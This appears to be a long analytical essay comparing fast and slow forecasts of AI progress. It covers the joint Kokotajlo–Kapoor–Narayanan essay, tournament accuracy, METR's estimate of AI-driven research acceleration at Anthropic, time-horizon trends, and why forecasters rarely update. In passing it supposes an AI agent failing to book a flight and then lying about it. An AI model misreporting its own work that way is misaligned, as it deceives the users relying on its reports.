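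Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they think people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Automating part of AI research will speed up the research overall, but not dramatically, because something else will become the bottleneck. AI will mostly be a tool that can't work autonomously for long periods, and industries will adopt it gradually.

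Much of this follows from the definition. If AI falls short of strong AGI, people must still do something better or more cheaply, so some work will be left for them. But it doesn't follow that change will be gradual. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did 95% of AI research almost instantly could make it nearly 20 times faster while still needing people for the rest. The definition therefore doesn't imply the rest of the claim, that AI that can do most things will not have such dramatic effects.

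Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept this, but add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all. Many people would also call the superhuman coder's fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027* dramatic, although it comes before strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026 that agents can now do some very long tasks almost unaided, so the line about autonomy needs qualifying too.

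The second claim is that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This is a limited concession, because the condition already assumes nearly everything they doubt. The definition of strong AGI includes autonomy, so the condition sets aside the autonomy crux. It also sets aside much of the institution crux, because deployment means that organisations are already using the AI.

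The economists surveyed for the 2026 working paper expected only modest growth even from very capable AI. Some of them might agree that strong AGI would transform the economy once organisations had deployed it, but expect deployment to take decades.

The two sides still disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive this way at all. Kokotajlo's team thinks it is more likely than not to do so within the decade. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They think their view might still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually by that route. This disagreement is mainly an experiment crux, although the question the two sides agree on is about the result of deploying AGI.

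### Phrases that cover different forecasts

The next three claims can be checked against events, but they leave plenty of room for disagreement. All six believe that AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. They think a single system could do so by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including difficult ones such as Humanity's Last Exam.

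The two camps disagree about what high benchmark scores would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's team agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. It treats benchmarks such as METR's RE-Bench as important evidence about how close AI is to automating AI research. High scores on these benchmarks would do little to settle the disagreement, because both camps already expect them.

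The fourth claim is that AI may keep failing at everyday tasks. None of the six "would be that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They agree that AI might do such tasks well on average and still occasionally make mistakes that no travel agent would, such as failing to book the flight and then lying about it. But Kokotajlo's team expects developers to fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it will take much longer.

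People with very different forecasts can honestly say that the same outcome wouldn't surprise them. Suppose a fast forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI will still be unreliable at booking flights at the end of 2029, and a slow forecaster gives 85%. Neither would be very surprised if it was. Yet reliable booking would favour the fast forecaster by 5 to 1 (75% against 15%), and continued failure would favour the slow one by 3.4 to 1 (85% against 25%). The six did not publish their probabilities, so an outcome they say wouldn't surprise them may still be a good test of their views.

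The word "probably" covers a similar range of probabilities. All six say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with most people still employed and AI unable to discover new science independently. But the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, and the essay concedes that their team agrees "only barely". Someone with a median of 2030 might well give a 40% chance of strong AGI before 2029, while in 2024 Narayanan gave at most a 1% chance of AGI, on a slightly different definition, by 2029 or 2030.

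The agreement also depended on when they wrote it. Seven months earlier, when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he could hardly have said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since shortened some of its estimates again, because AI coding agents improved faster than it expected.

The fifth claim, that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, only sets a minimum. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work. But they think the pace will depend on adoption and that people will still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to match the internet and then very rapidly become more important than any earlier technology.

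So the two teams may still expect different things before 2029, even though their search failed. They were looking for disagreements in which each side would confidently predict a different result. A convergent crux can rest on much less confident predictions, and the claim about everyday tasks may well contain one. A commenter asked what specific evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay doesn't answer this, but the two teams promised to keep working together on measures that could help distinguish their predictions.

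### Agreement on policy

The six claims about policy depend less on anyone's forecast. Both teams want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They think governments need more technical expertise, and they agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

Elsewhere they disagree about what will be necessary later. Both groups say that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other controls to help manage AI's effects, while Kokotajlo's team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. All six say that current AI must not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. But Kokotajlo's team thinks it might one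 day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, after rigorous proof that it is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a human job.

The final claim is that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. The two teams disagree about whether an explosion is likely, but they agree that companies should not hide rapid improvements from the public. Workshop participants also generally supported more transparency, though they disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some with government experience spoke well of AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over disclosures.

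## How the forecasts have fared

The six people who wrote the joint essay could not find a near-term event for which the two sides would confidently predict different results. But many earlier forecasts have now come due, including some from the 2022 tournament and *AI 2027*, so each side's predictions can be compared with what happened.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the tournament's accuracy in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

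| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. If we treat each group as one forecaster and the results as independent, together they favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results probably share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. In that case the four together are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, and each alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

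Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A slow forecaster could point out that companies have to build and pay for hydrogen plants, whereas an AI benchmark needs only a computer. Two technologies are not much evidence, but the errors are in the direction a slow forecaster would expect.

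Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about unlikely events, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Because accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's views about long-range risk, the superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks does not discredit their low estimates of extinction risk.

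More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### *AI 2027* falls behind, then pulls ahead

In 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that pace from the scenario's publication, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. The least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, where progress was far below 65% of the predicted pace. This shortfall matters because the rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up.

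By then the authors had already moved their dates back. During 2026 they moved them forward again, past where they had started.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo's median: 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
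| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All six authors of the update: likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the table shows the direction of the changes better than their size. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a later stage, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

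In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were unhappy with relying on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue.

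The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

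This evidence seems to support the scenario but count against the forecasting model that the same team used in August. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up of 1.7 or more that happened by November. The team should therefore be careful about its next estimate, and its November methods disagree with each other. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extending the trend in AI company employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and the team suspects that those reports are too optimistic.

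### What METR found at Anthropic

Much therefore depends on one assessment, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

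The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

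The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 fits these numbers, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. If the 1.4 estimate is nearer the truth, the same calculation gives only about 1.3, which would be much less surprising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who argued the fast side at the 2025 workshop, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

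Outsiders can't settle which figure is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but slow forecasters would want to examine the bottlenecks for themselves.

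Some fast forecasters think the assessment already shows that Anthropic has met the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress that is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had met it. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

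Data from OpenAI provide separate evidence of a change in 2026. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, or seven times as fast. This is not a measure of how much research has sped up, because larger models, better methods and better data all reduce log-perplexity, and nobody knows how a given reduction translates into useful work.

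Neither finding amounts to the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which required effective compute to grow as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate covers one company for about one year, uses a benchmark index, and starts its comparison in 2024. Even if the index and effective compute rose together and their earlier rates were the same, Anthropic would have made two years' progress in the past year and would need to make four years' progress in the next one to reach six.

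### The joint essay a year later

In the joint essay, all six writers expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks soon, and it is on course to do so. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's software tasks, among the hardest available, as nearly saturated. METR has since added much longer ones. Both camps made this prediction, so the evidence for it doesn't favour either.

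Their expectation about science has done worse. They wrote that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. In November 2026, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that the system had proved it by the third day of its run. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs by reading exponentially less data than an ordinary computer.

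People chose the conjecture and built the system, so whether this counts as discovering science independently depends on what "independently" means. If it includes deciding what is worth studying, the expectation could still hold in 2029. If it means finding an important result without a person supplying the ideas, the expectation failed more than two years early, at least in mathematics. Both camps had agreed to the expectation, Kokotajlo's team only barely, so both were wrong if it failed.

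The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration have done rather well on mathematics, since the probability they gave that AI would solve a famous open problem in the field by 2030 was twice the concerned group's.

Mathematics is also the science in which experiments matter least. A system can use a proof checker to find out within minutes whether an argument works. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a broader claim in *Import AI 477* (2026), where he describes AI in 2026 as beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. But a result in mathematics is weak evidence of how fast AI will make discoveries that depend on cells or crops.

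### Narayanan's forecast

On 9 July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal technology view was correct unless and until a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. Much of his evidence concerned reliability, which he thinks explains why people use AI agents for much less than the agents seem able to do.

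An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it always gets right, but could hardly leave the second unsupervised on anything important. The benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined gave both the same score. The team measured whether agents performed consistently, still worked despite small changes in their surroundings, detected their own failures, and failed in ways people could undo. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

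This is the best evidence for the slow forecasters' view because it measures what they had said would lag. But it comes from two benchmarks and from models older than those used for METR's November findings.

The reliability problem also affects consumer agents. In 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that he would significantly change his assessment if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell such assistants, but whether they work well enough to count is still disputed. In his keynote, Narayanan gave the rule of thumb that an agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being trusted where mistakes are costly. If he is right, current assistants should fall short, and one that reliably spent its owner's money without supervision would be a counterexample.

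**Jobs.** Narayanan used software as his test case for employment because programmers adopted AI agents early. He divided their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the product. Writing code was perhaps a third of it. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. His team also examined cases where companies had blamed AI for layoffs, and he said every one of those companies was under financial pressure anyway. He added that the number of radiologists had grown, despite a famous prediction that AI would replace them, and that the number of translators had stayed roughly stable.

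In a later note on Substack, Narayanan wrote that many companies had basically reached the point where AI writes all their code, and that they were releasing software moderately faster, but with unclear benefit to users. That is a success for his view, because many people had expected output to explode at that point. The employment figures are less useful for judging between the two views. In *AI 2027* the economy changes mainly in 2028, so a fast forecaster would also have expected plenty of radiologists in 2026.

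Revenue growth also suggests faster adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The growth rate has risen partly because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, makes up more of the total each year. Still, customers do not increase their spending this fast on products they have barely begun to use. Revenue does not show whether they have reorganised their work, the stage that Narayanan expects to take decades and thinks has hardly begun.

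Some of Narayanan's statements about AI self-improvement have held up better than others. In 2024 he saw a real chance that AI would automate AI research within five or ten years, and METR's findings fit that well. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 he was telling his audience that companies could achieve it in the lab, and asking them to suppose that one did so within a year.

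Narayanan's forecast for the economy did not change, because he thinks self-improvement would not automatically lead to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. He also pointed out that "self-improvement" covers very different things. At one extreme, a model might suggest small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep those that work, which software has done for years in a limited way. At the other, AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas feed into its development. METR's findings lie somewhere between these extremes. Narayanan has not said where in that range the discontinuity he allows for would begin, so no one can tell whether his exception applies.

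The evidence he had asked for, in a list he gave Cotra, also included AI companies trusting AI broadly enough to let it lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Anthropic has published a chart showing how much of its research work AI does at each of several levels of automation. The share at level 4 is rising quickly, and Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. The share at level 5, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still zero.

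Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily brings faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work that connects one task to the next, even if AI does every task that someone can specify. METR's estimate now suggests that progress has become faster, at least on work with clear answers. But the chart covers research, not purchasing or money, so this observation has not occurred as he described it. The other observations, such as a model becoming fluent in a language from a phrasebook alone, are harder to check because he and Cotra did not agree on a threshold or a judge.

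### Autonomy: long tasks, weak judgement

The clearest evidence so far is on autonomy, and it mostly favours the fast forecasters. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's time horizon for software tasks was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest figures, which put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

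In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The November measurement was 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. She had given up on that forecast too early, partly because these measurements are so noisy. Her March update relied on an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

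The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

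A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. If that continues, *AI 2027* will have been roughly right about the pace of AI research but will have greatly overestimated how long a task AI could handle in practice. That combination would be hard to explain under the scenario's own account of how the acceleration happens.

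METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design evaluations its researchers might use, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

Fast forecasters were right that AI would soon work alone for long periods when something can check the result, and slow forecasters were right that its judgement would lag. Neither side knows how much longer it will lag, or whether AI research needs as much judgement as people assume.

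### Experiments and institutions: little has come due

The acceleration at Anthropic might look like evidence that AI research does not have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it is partly the reverse. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but companies also use computing power to test researchers' ideas. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which:

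software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. The speed doubles only if the company also doubles the computing power for its experiments. A company whose researchers had twice as many ideas to test would have good reason to buy that computing power, and Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If so, the experiment crux still matters inside AI companies. They have eased the bottleneck by spending more, and the future pace would depend on how long they can keep doing so.

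There is hardly any evidence yet from outside AI companies. Narayanan said that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of people. No drug proposed by a 2026 model could have completed such trials, and a fast forecaster who expects superintelligence to shorten them would not have expected shorter trials before it existed.

The institutional forecasts are mostly about the years after very capable AI arrives, so they can't be judged yet either. But institutions have begun to slow AI's development, whereas the debates largely considered how they might slow its adoption. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that at the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. Two weeks is too short to turn a fast timeline into a slow one, but a much longer pause would do so. The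 AI Futures Project is campaigning for such a pause, and it made its 2027 forecast on the assumption that no substantial deliberate slowdown would happen. If 2028 arrives without a superhuman AI researcher, the two camps may therefore have to argue about whether the technology was harder than Kokotajlo thought or whether people deliberately slowed its development, as he had advised.

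## Why the participants rarely changed their minds

The fast forecasters who moved their dates in 2026 were mostly responding to new measurements of AI, not to anything slow forecasters had told them. Arguments had little effect in the 2022 and 2023 exercises either. A theorem from 1976 helps to show when it would be fair to conclude that somebody was being unreasonable.

### What agreement would require

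In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people with the same priors (the probabilities they give before seeing the evidence) can't hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. This is true even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

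Suppose two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other gets tails and gives 1/3. When they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, this is harder to work out, because three heads in four tosses would also lead to 2/3. Each may then trust their own tosses more at first, but if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will eventually agree.

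The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. If the first person would give the event a 60% chance in every one of these situations, whatever they had privately seen, then its probability across all of them is 60%. The same reasoning applies to the second person's number. Because the two share a prior, the event has only one probability across those situations, so their numbers must match.

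At least two of the theorem's conditions failed in the exercises. The first is common knowledge. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities but still disagree, because one can't be sure that the other knows theirs. Telling each other the numbers is enough only if they also trust each other. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, so some did not know the numbers. The 2023 participants did, but trusting each other was harder. People who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic errors. A sceptic who thinks AI safety researchers rely too much on long chains of reasoning will attribute their forecast of 25% partly to that habit and only partly to knowledge.

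The other condition is a shared prior. The 2023 sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On that view, even these starting points are conclusions from earlier experience. The participants could in principle have shared that experience, but a lifetime of it is too much to pass on in eight weeks of video calls.

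Lasting disagreement can come from different starting points, or from doubts about the other side's judgement that may be justified, so it does not prove that anyone was irrational.

### Why agreeing about the near term doesn't help

The two sides might still have expected events to bring them together, even if argument couldn't. A simpler piece of mathematics shows why they had little reason to. If a forecaster gives a crux a probability q of turning out "yes", then consistency requires that:

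forecast now = q × (forecast after a yes) + (1 − q) × (forecast after a no)

*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models can think of informative cruxes, uses the same equation. Now take two forecasters, A and B, who agree on q. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives:

gap now = q × (gap after a yes) + (1 − q) × (gap after a no)

The right-hand side is the gap A and B should expect after they learn the answer, and it equals their current gap. (If one answer would reverse which of them gives the higher forecast, the expected distance between them is larger than the current one.) The table compares a crux on which they agree with one on which they don't.

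| | Chance of a yes | Forecast now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same probability:** A | 35% | 60% | 90% | 43.8% |
| B | 35% | 10% | 20% | 4.6% |
| Gap | | 50 points | 70 points | 39.2 points |
| **Different probabilities:** A | 60% | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Gap | | 50 points | 35 points | 10 points |

With the shared probability, the expected gap is 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 39.2, which is still 50 points. The conclusion also holds with the logarithmic distance measure from the 2023 collaboration, under which the expected distance rises from 0.57 to 0.69.

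With different probabilities, either answer brings A and B closer. How much closer each expects to get depends on two things:

expected narrowing = (difference between their chances of a yes) × (how far the other person's forecast depends on the answer)

A and B are 50 points apart on the chance of a yes. B's forecast would be 50 points higher after a yes than after a no, so A expects the gap between their forecasts to narrow by half of that, to 25 points. A's forecast would be 75 points higher after a yes than after a no, so B expects the gap to narrow by 37.5 points, to 12.5.

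If two people agree about the crux, the first factor is zero, and it doesn't matter how open-minded they are. Participants in the 2025 workshop had roughly this problem when they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Likewise, if both camps gave the same probability to every combination of events before 2029, they would have no reason to expect those events to narrow the gap, though some outcomes still could, as a "no" would in the first example.

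The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, because otherwise "they would already disagree less". This isn't always true, since A and B in the second example disagree a lot and do have such a question. But their case would need an explanation, because after discussing the question A still gives a 60% probability and B 10% to an event only a few years away, and the two camps have rarely disagreed that much about anything so soon.

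The equations assume that a person's forecasts are consistent with each other, and often they aren't. The equations also don't explain why participants changed their minds so little after hearing the other side's arguments.

### Too little time, or too little that was new

Participants in the 2023 collaboration worked for weeks and could describe each other's arguments well, so too little engagement is a poor explanation for why they rarely changed their minds. It might explain the tournament's results, since the tournament covered many subjects.

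A study of a much shorter event suggests that familiarity matters more than time. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine people answered both times, but the results below exclude one who had never heard the arguments before.

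| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour of argument moved most newcomers toward the speaker's view, but none of the ten experts. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts did not hold their positions merely because they were already more worried.

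This evidence is only suggestive. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already about 50%. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and only two experts changed their answers. Still, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, supports the same conclusion. Its participants became slightly more concerned after reading articles about AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

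This pattern may be reasonable, since people who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But the pattern would look the same if experts had become attached to their views, and neither study provides a way to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, most participants in the exercises on AI's speed already knew the main arguments.

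The Harvard result also raises a problem for Scott Alexander's suspicion that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction. If the arguments were that new to them, one might have expected them to change their views as the newcomers did. Superforecasters may just be harder to persuade than people who go to book talks.

### Different meanings for the same words

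Participants often used the same word for different things. At the 2025 workshop, people who said "automation" had at least four different models in mind, and superforecasters in METR's pilot survey could not agree whether a threefold acceleration meant that AGI had arrived. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, which makes it hard to compare their views using a list of conditional questions. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks in terms of how fast research goes and Narayanan in terms of the stages a technology passes through, so a question that suits one view may hardly make sense in the other.

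Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much such differences matter. They used several language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, including steps the guests left unstated. They then compared optimists with pessimists and sorted each conflict by whether it concerned present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They counted a conflict as a root if it did not depend on any other.

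On existential risk, about 40% of root conflicts concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values, and only about 4% definitions. On jobs, the topic closest to the dispute between fast and slow forecasters, nearly half of root conflicts concerned forecasts and 38% causes, while almost none concerned definitions. Optimists tended to argue that automation has always created new work, while some pessimists argued that AI will break this pattern because it can replace thinking.

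Two of the guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun considers the dangers of AI manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence for good. One of their root disagreements was whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements followed from it.

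Koçak and colleagues may have undercounted disagreements about words. Most of the guests they compared had never debated each other, so nobody had asked what each of them meant. Two people who mean different things by "superintelligence" can look as if they disagree about when it will arrive. The joint essay of 2025 is a better test. Its six authors agreed on a definition of strong AGI, which cleared up some confusion, but they kept their different forecasts of when it would arrive, and most of the disagreement remained.

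### Theory, history and taste

The 2023 sceptics distrusted the long theoretical arguments that the concerned group relied on. This would explain why discussion did little to persuade them, since they would distrust even a better argument of that kind.

This explanation fits the dispute about speed less well, because both camps rely on history, but on different parts of it. Narayanan and Kapoor look at how electricity and computers spread, while Kokotajlo extends recent trends in AI. Each side can reasonably call the other's choice of history selective. An economist who expects modest growth from very capable AI also relies on a theory about bottlenecks as well as on past growth rates.

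The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted adversarial collaboration, came to think that preferences for particular kinds of evidence and theory run deep. He said in *Adversarial Collaboration* that he took seriously only challenges that used his favourite kinds of experiment, and that his basic tastes in theories had been in place since his early twenties, before graduate school. If forecasters are similar, a debate about AI is partly between people who find different kinds of evidence convincing, and two months is a short time to change what convinces them.

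The organisers also saw hints that the two groups differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers of the results guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either group's conscientiousness or openness. The sceptics were also mostly superforecasters, whose work rewards careful habits, so the apparent differences may reflect profession rather than personality.

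### Peers, selection and reputation

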